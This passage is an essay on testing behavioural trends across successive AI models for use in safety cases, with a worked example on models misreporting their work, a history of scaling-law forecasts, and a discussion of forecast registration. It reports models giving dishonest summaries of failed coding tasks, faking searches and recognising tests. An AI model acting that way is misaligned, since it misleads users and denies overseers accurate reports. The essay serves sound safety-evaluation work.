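# Out-of-sample validation of behavioural trends in AI safety cases

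## What a behavioural trend is asked to prove in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear plants and aircraft have them, and the companies that build the most capable AI models have started to write them too. Some of the evidence about a new AI model can come from its predecessors. Suppose a developer has measured how often each of its last few models did some undesirable thing, and the rate has dropped steadily or hardly moved. This pattern is a behavioural trend, and the developer may argue that the next model will fit it. Out-of-sample validation tests the trend by using it to predict results that played no part in finding it, then checking those predictions.

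### Claim, argument and evidence

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four components. The objective is the top-level claim, which states what must be true for the system to be safe enough. In their illustrative sketch, the yearly chance that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The scope sets the conditions under which the claim holds, such as who can access the model and what safeguards surround it. The evidence includes test results and expert reviews. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and readers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them.

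People tend to leave out the argument that links a safety case's evidence to its claims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on safety engineering, which has used safety cases since Britain's nuclear industry adopted them in 1965. It cites a published AI example in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, without an argument. A safety case that relies on a trend can make the same mistake. If the evidence is that the rate fell across four models, and the claim is that the next model's rate will be acceptable, the safety case still has to explain why the evidence supports the claim.

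### From what a model can do to what it tends to do

Early AI safety cases had little need for behavioural trends, because they argued that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how to make this argument. A red team (people who play the attacker) works out how the model or its users might do serious harm, then designs simpler proxy tasks that any model capable of the harm should manage. The developer trains the model specifically to do these tasks, and if the model still fails, it presumably lacks the capability. Much of the argument's appeal is that it does not require knowing what the model is inclined to do.

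An inability argument is appealing only as long as the model keeps failing at the dangerous task. In January 2025 the evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted, in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". They have now failed for some dangers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 puts the model above one threshold because it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic still judges, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon.

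Tests can also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic had less confidence in its assessment of a stronger, unreleased model than in its earlier assessments because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, advises that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold.

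Developers can fall back on control arguments, in which they concede that the model might do harm if left alone but claim that monitoring and restrictions would stop it. But *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that control also requires the model's capability to stay below a threshold. A control argument assumes that the red team's best attack is at least as good as the model's, which becomes hard to defend once the model is about as capable as a human expert. Developers are then left with what Clymer and colleagues call a trustworthiness argument, the claim that the model could do the harm but reliably will not.

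An argument from a behavioural trend concerns propensity. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) distinguish a model's propensities, or behavioural tendencies, from its capabilities, the things it would usually succeed at if it tried. A model may be able to explain how to make a bioweapon but have no propensity to do so.

Propensity doesn't seem to follow capability closely. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' scores for harmful propensity with their ratings on LMArena, a widely used measure of general language ability, and found only a weak correlation. So although developers already track capability in great detail, a developer that wants to rely on a trend in propensity has to measure propensity itself and show that forecasts from that trend have been correct.

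### An example: models that misreport their work

A model might write software alone for several hours and then send its user a summary that leaves out failed tests or a feature it never built. The model is able to report these problems, and how often it leaves them out is a propensity.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports a very similar measurement. Anthropic takes transcripts of coding work that contain clear signs of failure, places them in the model's context as though the model had done the work, and asks it for a summary. The transcripts are meant to tempt the model into dishonesty, since they come from earlier training runs in which the model being trained misled the user. Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 was dishonest far less often, and Mythos 5 slightly more often than Opus 4.8.

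The resulting percentage depends on both the model and the instrument, which is everything that turns behaviour into a number: prompts, environment, tools, grader and scoring rule. Here the instrument includes the choice of transcripts and the wording of the request, which is sometimes neutral and sometimes opens with "Looks like you did a great job!" Wording can matter a good deal. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) deliberately shifted the propensities of six families of models in both directions and measured how far each one moved.

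A behavioural trend is a regular change, or a regular absence of change, in a measured propensity across successive models. Measurements from different instruments do not form a single trend. For example, Anthropic's September card reports that Mythos 5.1 falsely claims less often than previous models that it has finished a task, but this finding comes from a broad automated audit, so it can't be the next point on the June chart.

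### Fitting a curve and forecasting a model

In an invented example, a developer gives the same 200 tasks to four successive generations of its model and counts 120, 73, 47 and 36 misreports. It wants to use the fifth generation in a setting where human reviewers can cope as long as the model misreports no more than 20% of its tasks. The safety case needs to show that the fifth generation will stay within that limit.

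One curve falls towards a floor of 12%, with the gap above the floor halving every generation, so the rate for generation n is 12 + 48 × (1/2)^(n−1). Another is a parabola, 92 − 36.5n + 4.5n².

| Generation | Measured rate | Halving curve | Parabola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36.5% | 36% | 37% |
| 3 | 23.5% | 24% | 23% |
| 4 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 5 | not yet known | 15% | 22% |

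The two curves fit equally well. Each passes exactly through the first and last measurements and misses the middle two by half a percentage point, or one task in 200. Both have three parameters, so parameter count gives no reason to prefer either. The measured rates would vary by about three points by chance if the developer drew a new set of tasks. But the curves' predictions for the fifth generation differ by seven points, and the 20% limit lies between them.

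The parabola climbs past 100% by the ninth generation, which is a good reason to reject it as a long-run law. But that reason comes from knowing what a percentage is, not from the four measurements, and it leaves open whether the rate will turn upwards at the next model. Real rates do change direction. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, counted hateful content in real ChatGPT conversations with four successive OpenAI models and found 11.4, 38.0, 17.8 and 39.0 cases per 100,000 replies. A parabola through the first three figures puts the fourth below zero.

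Fitting a curve is therefore different from forecasting with it. Someone fitting a curve has seen every point and can keep trying shapes until one looks right, and with enough adjustable parameters one always will. A forecast is about a model whose result had no influence on the choice of curve. If the developer had predicted 15% before anyone ran the fifth generation, and the result was 15%, that would be some evidence against the parabola, whereas the closeness of the original fit is almost no evidence.

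### Three things that can be held out

Data are held out if nobody used them in any way to form the prediction they test. In the misreporting example, a developer could hold out three different things, and using "out-of-sample" for all of them causes a lot of confusion.

The easiest out-of-sample test uses new test items on the same model. The developer writes 200 new tasks, predicts that the fourth generation will again misreport about 18% of them, and runs the test. A successful prediction supports the modest claim that this model misreports at about this rate under similar test conditions, and that the original figure did not depend on the particular tasks first used.

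A second option is to hold out data from real use of the same model. If the trend holds there, it supports a claim about the model in the setting that the safety case covers, but this is much harder to achieve. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue, on evidence they call preliminary, that a model's answers to short hypothetical scenarios poorly predict what it does as an agent with tools, because the inputs, available actions, interaction with the environment and internal processing all differ. Models can also often recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests and only 5.4% of the real conversations. A model may behave the same way when it recognises a test, but we can't assume that it does.

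Anthropic says it believes that relative performance on its summary test predicts behaviour in production. It adds that the test transcripts are shorter than those of similar failures in real use, and that the model under test did not write them. Anthropic may well be right, and a comparison with held-out real use would settle the question.

Williams and colleagues carried out such a comparison for other behaviours. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply, had a newer model write a fresh one and used graders to count the bad replies. They then applied the same graders to real conversations with the newer model. Across 60 pairs of a model and a type of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). Some predictions were still badly wrong. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it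 had run a search. This happened 35.2 times per 100,000 replies, 21 times the predicted rate of 1.7.

None of this tests a trend, because the method requires access to the new model. To test a trend across generations, the developer has to hold out the next model. It uses the first four generations to predict 15% for the fifth, then checks the prediction once the fifth is available. If the prediction is correct, it supports the claim that models from this series go on behaving as the pattern suggests. A safety case that cites a model's predecessors depends on this kind of claim. Anthropic relies on one when it says that a dramatic change in behaviour between two very similar models is unlikely, though possible.

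Williams and colleagues also used an intermediate method for some categories. They fitted a line relating test scores to real-use rates in three earlier models, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate from its own test score. This method assumed that the relation between test scores and real-use rates would hold for a new generation, but it still required testing the new model. Their simplest comparison needed no access to GPT-5.4 because it assumed that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

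Success with one kind of held-out evidence does not guarantee success with the others. The fourth generation could misreport at a rate of 18% on every fresh set of tasks and far more often in settings it classified as unobserved. Even if test results matched real use perfectly for four generations, the fifth generation's rate could still be 15% or 22%. A developer could also forecast each new model's test score correctly while the test had little to do with real use. If a safety case depends on a claim about the next model in real use, the developer's record has to include forecasts of real use for models that were new at the time.

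Once a new model exists, the developer should usually test it directly. But Buhl and colleagues note that a safety case may also inform the decision to begin a training run, when there is nothing yet to test. Their sketch of a safety case already includes trend extrapolation as evidence, though for capabilities. A trend can also serve as a partly separate check when a new model's test results are in doubt because it may have recognised the tests.

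Safety engineers have a deeper objection to relying on a behavioural trend alone. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of the engineering decisions that went into it, and that not crashing in testing is only one part of the case. A behavioural trend by itself is like that test record. It also needs a record of forecasts and an explanation of why the pattern should hold.

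For the misreporting trend, such a record would have five parts. The developer must fix its forecast before it knows the fifth generation's result. It must score the forecast fairly, including by comparing it with simpler guesses such as no change. The instrument must stay the same, so that "misreport" means the same thing in the fifth generation as in the first. The forecasts must have succeeded over enough sufficiently independent generations to make luck a poor explanation. Finally, there must be a reason beyond the curve to think that the next model continues the series.

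## How scaling laws for training loss came to be trusted

AI developers already stake large sums on one kind of trend across models. As they train larger language models on more text, the models' average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law, and developers use small models to forecast a large one's error. Researchers have been fitting, testing and correcting these curves for language models since at least 2020, so their record is a natural standard for judging behavioural trends. That record is messier than its reputation, since two of the best-known papers contained serious errors and the clearest cases of publishing a forecast before the result came only in 2026.

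### The law and a worked example

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. Developers report the average loss over a large body of text, and lower is better. A loss of 3.7 means that the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 2.5%, and a loss of 1.9 means about 15%.

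Forecasts of "training loss", as it is often called, usually concern the loss on text that the model did not train on. To test the trend, the developer has to hold out a larger model, because holding out text does not test it.

In its simplest useful form, the law is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, and L(C) is the loss that a model trained with that much compute should reach. E is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, because even a perfect model could not know which of several sensible words a writer will choose next. The second term is the gap between the model's loss and E. A is the size of that gap at one unit of compute, and α determines how quickly the gap shrinks as compute grows. The gap is a straight line with slope −α when plotted against compute with both axes logarithmic, which makes the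 curve easy to extend.

Suppose a developer trains three models with 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 operations and measures losses of 3.70, 3.10 and 2.68. (The numbers are invented but about the right size.) If the floor is 1.7, the gaps above it are 2.00, 1.40 and 0.98, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gap by 0.7. If the developer counts compute in units of 10^18 operations, A is 2 and α is 0.155, since 10^(−0.155) is 0.7. To forecast the loss of a model trained with 10^24 operations, 10,000 times as many as the largest of the three, the developer multiplies the last gap by 0.7 four more times, which gives 0.98 × 0.7^4 = 0.24, and adds back the floor to get 1.94.

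This calculation assumes that the training recipe stays the same. The recipe is everything about how the developer makes a model apart from its scale: the data, the architecture and the training methods. The calculation also assumes that the developer divides its compute sensibly between model size and amount of training text. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so the same compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on a lot. The curve describes the best split, which proved hard to find.

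### A good curve and bad advice

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published the first widely used version of the law in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, with sizes from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power of compute, model size or data, whichever was the limiting factor, and some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. For compute the exponent was 0.050, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%. Their equation allowed loss to approach zero. They saw no levelling off at the largest scales they tried, but they pointed out that it had to happen eventually, because natural language is never perfectly predictable.

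"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also gave a rough estimate of where its compute law should fail. It calculated that an efficient developer should increase training data only slowly, in proportion to about C^0.26, where C is compute. It also found that when data is the bottleneck, loss falls as D^(−0.095), where D is the number of tokens. Together, these results meant that loss could fall no faster than about C^(−0.03), but the compute law had it falling as C^(−0.050). Beyond some level of compute, the law would therefore predict a lower loss than the data could support.

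Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing near 10^24 operations, with about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, and warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. They wondered whether a model at that point, with a loss of about 1.7, would have learned all the reliable information in text.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended using extra compute mostly to train bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model about five times larger on only about twice as much text. A direct fit to the best model sizes showed them growing as C^0.73, where C is compute, and a derivation from a separate equation for learning curves gave C^0.71.

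In 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, showed that both answers were wrong. It used results from more than 400 models with up to about 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and data should each grow roughly as the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, a developer should make both about 3.2 times larger.

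Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the claim with a large training run. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The team used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on the large majority of tests and was much cheaper to run. By then several developers, including OpenAI with GPT-3, had trained very large models on relatively little text.

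Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the gap between their scaling law and Kaplan's to the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for runs of different lengths and measured losses partway through. A model partway through a long run has not yet taken its final small steps, so its loss is higher than that of a model whose run was scheduled to end at that point. Porian and colleagues (2024) later reproduced both laws and traced the gap mainly to other causes, including compute that Kaplan's team had left out of its count and settings that suited some model sizes better than others.

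Two calculations agreed to within a few per cent, but their agreement did not rule out error because both used the same flawed runs. The loss curve still described reasonably well what happened when developers followed that recipe, but it did not show that a different split would have given a lower curve.

The contradiction Kaplan and colleagues noticed probably came from the same mistake. If data grows as C^0.5, as the Chinchilla paper recommended, the data-limited loss falls as about C^(−0.048). That is almost the same rate as in the compute law, so most of the conflict disappears.

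### A bad fit that lasted two years

Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best split in three ways. One was to fix a compute budget, train models of several sizes on as much text as the budget allowed, and see which size reached the lowest loss. Another was to find the lowest loss that any of their training runs had reached at each level of compute. The remaining method fitted an equation with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

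L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (Hoffmann et al., 2022) modelled loss as L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, and reported E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a fixed compute budget C, the model size that minimises this loss grows as C^(β/(α+β)), so modest changes in the exponents change the recommended size.

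In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a chart in the original paper. The published equation fitted those points badly, and their fit gave E = 1.82, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. For a 10,000-fold increase in compute, the original exponents imply a model about 64 times larger, and the corrected ones about 114 times larger. A member of the Chinchilla team then confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early.

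The stated uncertainty was also far too small. Hoffmann and colleagues had given a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on model size. Such intervals shrink with the square root of the number of runs, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals this narrow would take more than 600,000 runs. Hoffmann and colleagues had probably made fewer than 500, so their intervals were about 35 times too narrow.

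Chinchilla's main advice still holds, because the other two methods did not use the faulty equation and the corrected fit agrees with them. It also holds despite a separate problem, an ambiguity of up to 15.2% in the paper's model sizes. But the faulty equation and its intervals went uncorrected for two years in one of the field's best-known papers.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss, whereas the fits discussed so far were to models that already existed. OpenAI fitted L(C) = aC^b + c, the same law in different notation (b is negative and c is the floor), to smaller models trained by the same methods. These used "at most 10,000x less compute", which seems to mean that even the largest used about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The loss was measured on internal code that OpenAI had kept out of the training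 data. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run, and reported that it matched the final loss with high accuracy.

An extrapolation that long is impressive, and GPT-4 was a suitable model to hold out as a test. But for outsiders, the evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenAI published the forecast in March 2023, together with the result. It gave a chart but no figure for the error, and it withheld GPT-4's size, compute and data. Readers have to trust OpenAI about when it fixed the forecast, and they can't know whether it made others that failed.

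I see no reason to put that more strongly as a suspicion, because OpenAI needed the forecast for its own purposes.

A run of that size is too expensive to tune by trial and error, so the company had to know in advance what its methods would produce. It also recorded forecasts for part of a coding test before training finished. It wrote that it hoped recording forecasts before large training runs would become a common goal in the field.

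### Marin's public forecasts

Marin, an open project that David Hall and Percy Liang began at Stanford in 2024, does this regularly. The non-profit Open Athena now employs Marin's full-time engineers, and the team publishes its code, data recipes and training logs as it works.

In 2026 Marin released Delphi, a family of models that all follow one recipe, with compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations. The team fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and held out the ones at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 operations. It trained the held-out models with several random seeds, the starting values that make otherwise identical runs differ. The largest Delphi model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast of its final loss was within 0.2% and used 1/300 of the compute of the run. Marin describes the forecast as pre-registered, but its public page for the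 models doesn't date the registration, so the size of the error is easier to check than the forecast's timing.

Percentage errors in loss can mislead because loss changes slowly with compute. On the invented curve above, a developer who forecast no change from a model 300 times smaller would be wrong by about 23% at 10^23 operations, so an error of 0.2% is very good. It corresponds to a difference of about 8% in compute. A 1% error sounds almost as small but corresponds to a difference of about 50%.

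The timing is clearer for Marin's next test. In spring 2026 the team launched a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token (here, 16 billion out of 129 billion). *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the forecast loss as 2.252, registered at about the time of the launch and roughly a month before the post. The model did slightly better than forecast. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) puts the difference at under 1%, so the final loss was between about 2.23 and 2.25. In a test of the scaling law, this counts as an error just as much as a loss equally far above the forecast would.

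*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that a second mixture-of-experts model, Snowball, also came within 1% of its loss target. Marin then trained a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active on each token. On 2 September, a couple of weeks into the run, Open Athena announced a public forecast of the model's final score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss on many kinds of text (*Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). The forecast again relied on runs 300 times smaller. The next day, Hall wrote that training was so far matching the team's predictions. The run finished on 5 November.

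This forecast is a weaker test than the earlier ones, however precise it is. Open Athena called it a lower bound on performance because Marin meant to keep improving the model during training. The team updated the data mix partway through and increased the context length twice. If the model scored better than forecast, we couldn't tell whether the law was accurate or the changes had helped. Only a worse score would count clearly against the law.

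### Several curves through the same points

A fitted scaling law can forecast loss correctly even if some of the numbers in it are wrong. Curves that fit the same measurements equally well can give very different estimates of compute efficiency, the amount of compute a model needs to reach a given loss.

In the invented example, the developer never observes the floor E, so it has to infer E from the way the curve bends, and the curve bends very little across three small models. If the developer assumes a higher floor, it can still fit those models' losses by assuming that loss approaches the floor faster.

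| Compute (operations) | Floor 1.5 | Floor 1.7 | Floor 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| 10^19 | 3.11 | 3.10 | 3.09 |
| 10^20 | 2.68 | 2.68 | 2.68 |
| 3 × 10^22 | 2.04 | 2.11 | 2.18 |
| 10^24 | 1.84 | 1.94 | 2.05 |
| Compute needed for a loss of 2.05 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 9.5 × 10^23 |

All three curves match the measured losses to within about 0.01, a difference that ordinary variation between runs could hide. At 10^24 operations, the highest forecast is about 11% above the lowest. But the compute the curves predict is needed to reach a loss of 2.05 differs 34-fold, because the curves are nearly flat there and a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Developers face this problem when they estimate how much compute a new recipe saves, since the answer may depend mostly on a loss floor that nobody has measured.

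Distinguishing between the curves requires training a model far beyond the range used to fit them. At 3 × 10^22 operations, 300 times as many as the largest of the three small models used, a loss within 0.2% of any one forecast would rule out the other two. A long extrapolation like Delphi's is therefore much stronger evidence than another close fit.

Behavioural trends raise horizontal questions too, such as how many generations it will take for misreporting to fall below 10%. The first four measurements might look much the same whether the rate is approaching a floor of 12%, in which case it will never fall below 10%, or a floor of 8%, in which case it may do so within a few generations.

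### Why developers came to rely on the curve

OpenAI chose to forecast loss because it tends to be less noisy than other measures, partly because it averages over many small tests, one per token. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for testing, whereas the developer in the misreporting example had 200 tasks. But two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, split into the same tokens. Dial warns against comparing Snowball's training loss with the 129-billion-parameter model's, because Snowball trained on more code, which is easier to predict.

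Developers also worked hard to make loss predictable. A large focus of the GPT-4 project was building training methods that behave predictably across scales. Marin learned the need for such methods from an earlier model with 32 billion parameters. Hall admits that the team more or less guessed the settings for that model. Its loss kept spiking, and the team had to change the architecture partway through training.

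Small changes can destabilise training. Dial reports that one of Marin's small test models appeared to train well until the team raised a single learning rate by 20%. The largest spikes in the gradient, the signal that adjusts the parameters, then rose from about 6 times the median to about 60 times. Marin therefore kept the 535-billion-parameter run close to the designs of its two previous mixture-of-experts models, which had trained stably. That evidence of stability would not have applied to a very different design, so a big departure would have needed a bigger advantage to justify the risk.

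When the recipe changes, developers need a new curve. Hall reports a theoretical 6.7-fold speedup over the Delphi recipe for the 129-billion-parameter model. If that means the new recipe needs 6.7 times less compute to reach the same loss, then on a curve like the invented one, a forecast of the model's loss based on the old recipe would have been about 4% too high. Marin's forecast for the new recipe was off by less than 1%.

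Fitting a new curve is practical because a team can train hundreds of tiny models and measure the loss of each. A developer studying misreporting can't do this, because a tiny model cannot write software alone for several hours and so has no work to misreport. The developer has only a handful of large models, and it probably made each one somewhat differently.

Rival teams also checked the work. DeepMind found the mistake in OpenAI's advice, and outside researchers found the mistake in DeepMind's equation using only a published chart. They were a little lucky that the chart was enough, since papers on scaling laws often leave out details that others need to reproduce the fit.

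Developers examined scaling laws more carefully because large training runs were expensive. Marin had 768 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, about 80 days for training and a December deadline, so it could not expect a second attempt if the run went wrong. DeepMind's faulty equation may have lasted so long because developers who only wanted to know how much text to use could follow the simpler, sound rule of increasing model size and data together.

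Trust in scaling laws for training loss has never depended on a settled theory. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws. They also warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in what models can do.

Pretraining loss is only loosely tied to ability, as the figures OpenAI has published for its models show. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz discusses these figures in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from reasoning models and post-training, the further training that follows pretraining. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

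The loss law has even less to do with behaviour. Its successful forecasts concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the behaviour that matters to a safety case develops in post-training, when developers teach the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Feuer (2026) writes in *Post-Training in the Open* that Marin had focused on pretraining since it began and that post-training brings its own challenges, including a shortage of good public data. Two models could finish pretraining with the same loss, go through different post-training, and end up misreporting 10% and 60% of their tasks. None of the forecasts for GPT-4, Delphi or Marin's later models would have helped to predict which model would misreport more.

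## Fixing a forecast before the outcome is known

Readers can check that Marin's forecast for its largest model came before the result, but for GPT-4 they have to trust OpenAI that it did. Most people feel that the order matters, but it is hard to explain why, since the forecast and the result would be the same two numbers either way.

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers say a theory accommodates a result if its author used the result to build it, and predicts the result otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a long dispute about whether predictions support a theory more than accommodations do. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts something surprising can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant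 vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later argued that a mere guess gains nothing from coming before the facts that verify it. He thought predictions seem special only because people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it.

Patrick Maher uses a thought experiment to argue for the value of prediction. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Both end up with the same theory and the same evidence, but we'd trust only the second person about the hundredth toss, because the first has only repeated results they had already seen. The chance of guessing 99 fair tosses correctly is about one in 6 × 10^29, so the second person almost certainly has a method that works.

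Colin Howson gives a counterexample. Someone draws a large number of tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and finds that 30% are black. The obvious hypothesis is that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. Although this hypothesis comes straight from the data, the data support it very well because we already know how drawing tickets from an urn works.

A developer that studies misreporting needs an advance forecast for some inferences but not for others. If its fourth-generation model misreports 18% of 200 tasks, the developer can estimate from that sample that the model's rate on such tasks is about 18%, with no advance forecast. It does need one when it draws a curve through four generations, because nobody knows how misreporting ought to change from one generation to the next, and the developer chose the shape of the curve after seeing the points.

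In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober explain the difference between prediction and accommodation by overfitting, which happens when a theory fits the noise in its data as well as the real pattern. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. A theory can't have overfitted data that its author never used, so a successful prediction is a sign that the author built the theory well. If we could see directly that a theorist who accommodated the data had been careful, for instance by penalising a curve for every extra parameter, it wouldn't matter whether the theory came before or after the data.

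This seems right, but it gives a developer little excuse for skipping the forecast. The usual guards against overfitting work poorly on four data points, and a penalty for extra parameters can't tell apart equally complex curves like the halving curve and the parabola. Outsiders also can't see how many curves, task sets and definitions of "misreport" the developer tried before it chose the ones it published. A reliably dated forecast shows that the developer didn't choose any of these to suit the new result.

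The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed had it been false. A curve that the developer draws after seeing the result cannot fail. But an advance forecast can be an easy test too. If the developer predicts that the fifth generation will misreport between 0% and 40% of its tasks, the forecast will probably succeed whether or not the trend is real.

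### What a registration has to fix

A registered forecast is a prediction recorded before the outcome is known, along with its measure and scoring rule. "Misreporting will keep falling" is too vague, because the developer could decide later which model counts, what misreporting is and how large a fall it had predicted.

| Item | What the developer registers |
|---|---|
| Target model | The next model it finishes training as a successor to generation 4, whether or not it releases it; final weights, default settings; the largest if there are several sizes |
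| Behaviour | The model's closing summary states or implies that something succeeded when the task log shows that it failed or is missing |
| Instrument | The 200 tasks, prompts, tools, grader and grading instructions used for generations 1 to 4, with a digital fingerprint of every file |
| Expected value | 15% |
| 90% interval | 10% to 20% |
| Scoring rule | Distance from 15% in percentage points, reported beside the distance from 18%, the previous model's rate |
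| Exclusions | Tasks that crash before the model writes a summary, after one rerun; if more than 10 tasks drop out, the test is void and the developer reports it as void |
| Failure | Any rate below 10% or above 20% |
| Prior knowledge | Nobody has run these tasks on any version of generation 5 |
| Publication | Within 30 days of the test, whatever the result |

The entry for the target model covers unreleased models because, if it named only the next released model, a developer could shelve one that misreported half its tasks, try again, and claim success with the replacement. The forecast also fails if the new model does much better than expected. A misreporting rate of 4% would be good for users, but it would mean that the developer doesn't understand the trend it wants to rely on.

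Chance variation in a test of 200 tasks accounts for about four points of the interval on either side. The rest allows for some error in the curve. With these figures the developer can work out how severe the test is before running it. If the halving curve is right and the true rate is 15%, the result will fall inside the interval about 96% of the time. If the parabola is right and the true rate is 22%, the result will still come out at 20% or lower about 27% of the time, simply by luck. So a pass would be only modest evidence against the parabola. Had the developer used 1,000 tasks throughout, the parabola would get through only about 7% of the time. (These calculations treat the tasks as independent.)

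### Who can check the date

*State of the field*, a review of why novel prediction matters, describes a case in which a scientist passes off data already gathered as a successful prediction. It quotes the view that this lie resembles fabricating results. Hitchcock and Sober's account can explain why, even if the timing of a prediction is only a sign of good method, because readers rely on that sign and the lie makes it unreliable. The value of registering a forecast therefore depends on who could have tampered with the registration.

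A private note is the weakest record of a forecast, because its author can rewrite it, or discard it if the forecast fails. An internal company record is better, because colleagues can see it and an alteration may leave traces. But outsiders can't inspect it, and if it is kept in Git, the most common system for recording changes to files, its dates are easy to set by hand.

Outcome-blinded analysis is useful when the results already exist. The analyst fixes the method before looking at them. This protects against fitting the method to the results only if the analyst knows nothing about them, and analysts often have a rough idea of what a dataset shows from papers, talks or colleagues.

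A public timestamp lets anyone check when the forecaster filed the plan. Researchers often get one from the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public repository that dates and preserves study plans. The timestamp doesn't show what the forecaster already knew, and it doesn't prevent them from filing several forecasts. If a developer files five sealed forecasts, of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%, and later opens only the closest, any result from 2.5% to 27.5% will be within 2.5 points of the opened forecast.

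With third-party custody, an independent body holds the forecasts, obtains the results and publishes both. This makes it hard for the developer to hide a failed forecast after submitting it. But the developer can still run the test privately before submitting a forecast, or submit forecasts only for the behaviours it finds easy to predict.

Unreported failures can make a record misleading even if every published forecast is genuine. A developer with no forecasting skill would get about ten right if it forecast whether each of 20 behaviours would become more or less common in its next model. If it published only those ten, its record would look perfect. A registry should therefore number every forecast and keep the failed, void and withdrawn ones on the list.

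### Eleven forecasts about coming models

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) registered 11 forecasts, most of them about coming models. The team had tested 49 models in emotional-support conversations, using other language models as judges. One of their scales, from 1 to 10, measures advice restraint, a model's ability to hold back from offering solutions when the user wants to be heard. The average score fell by 2.44 points between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The team suspected that training models to be helpful had taught them to give too much advice, and on 25 May 2026 it recorded what it expected next.

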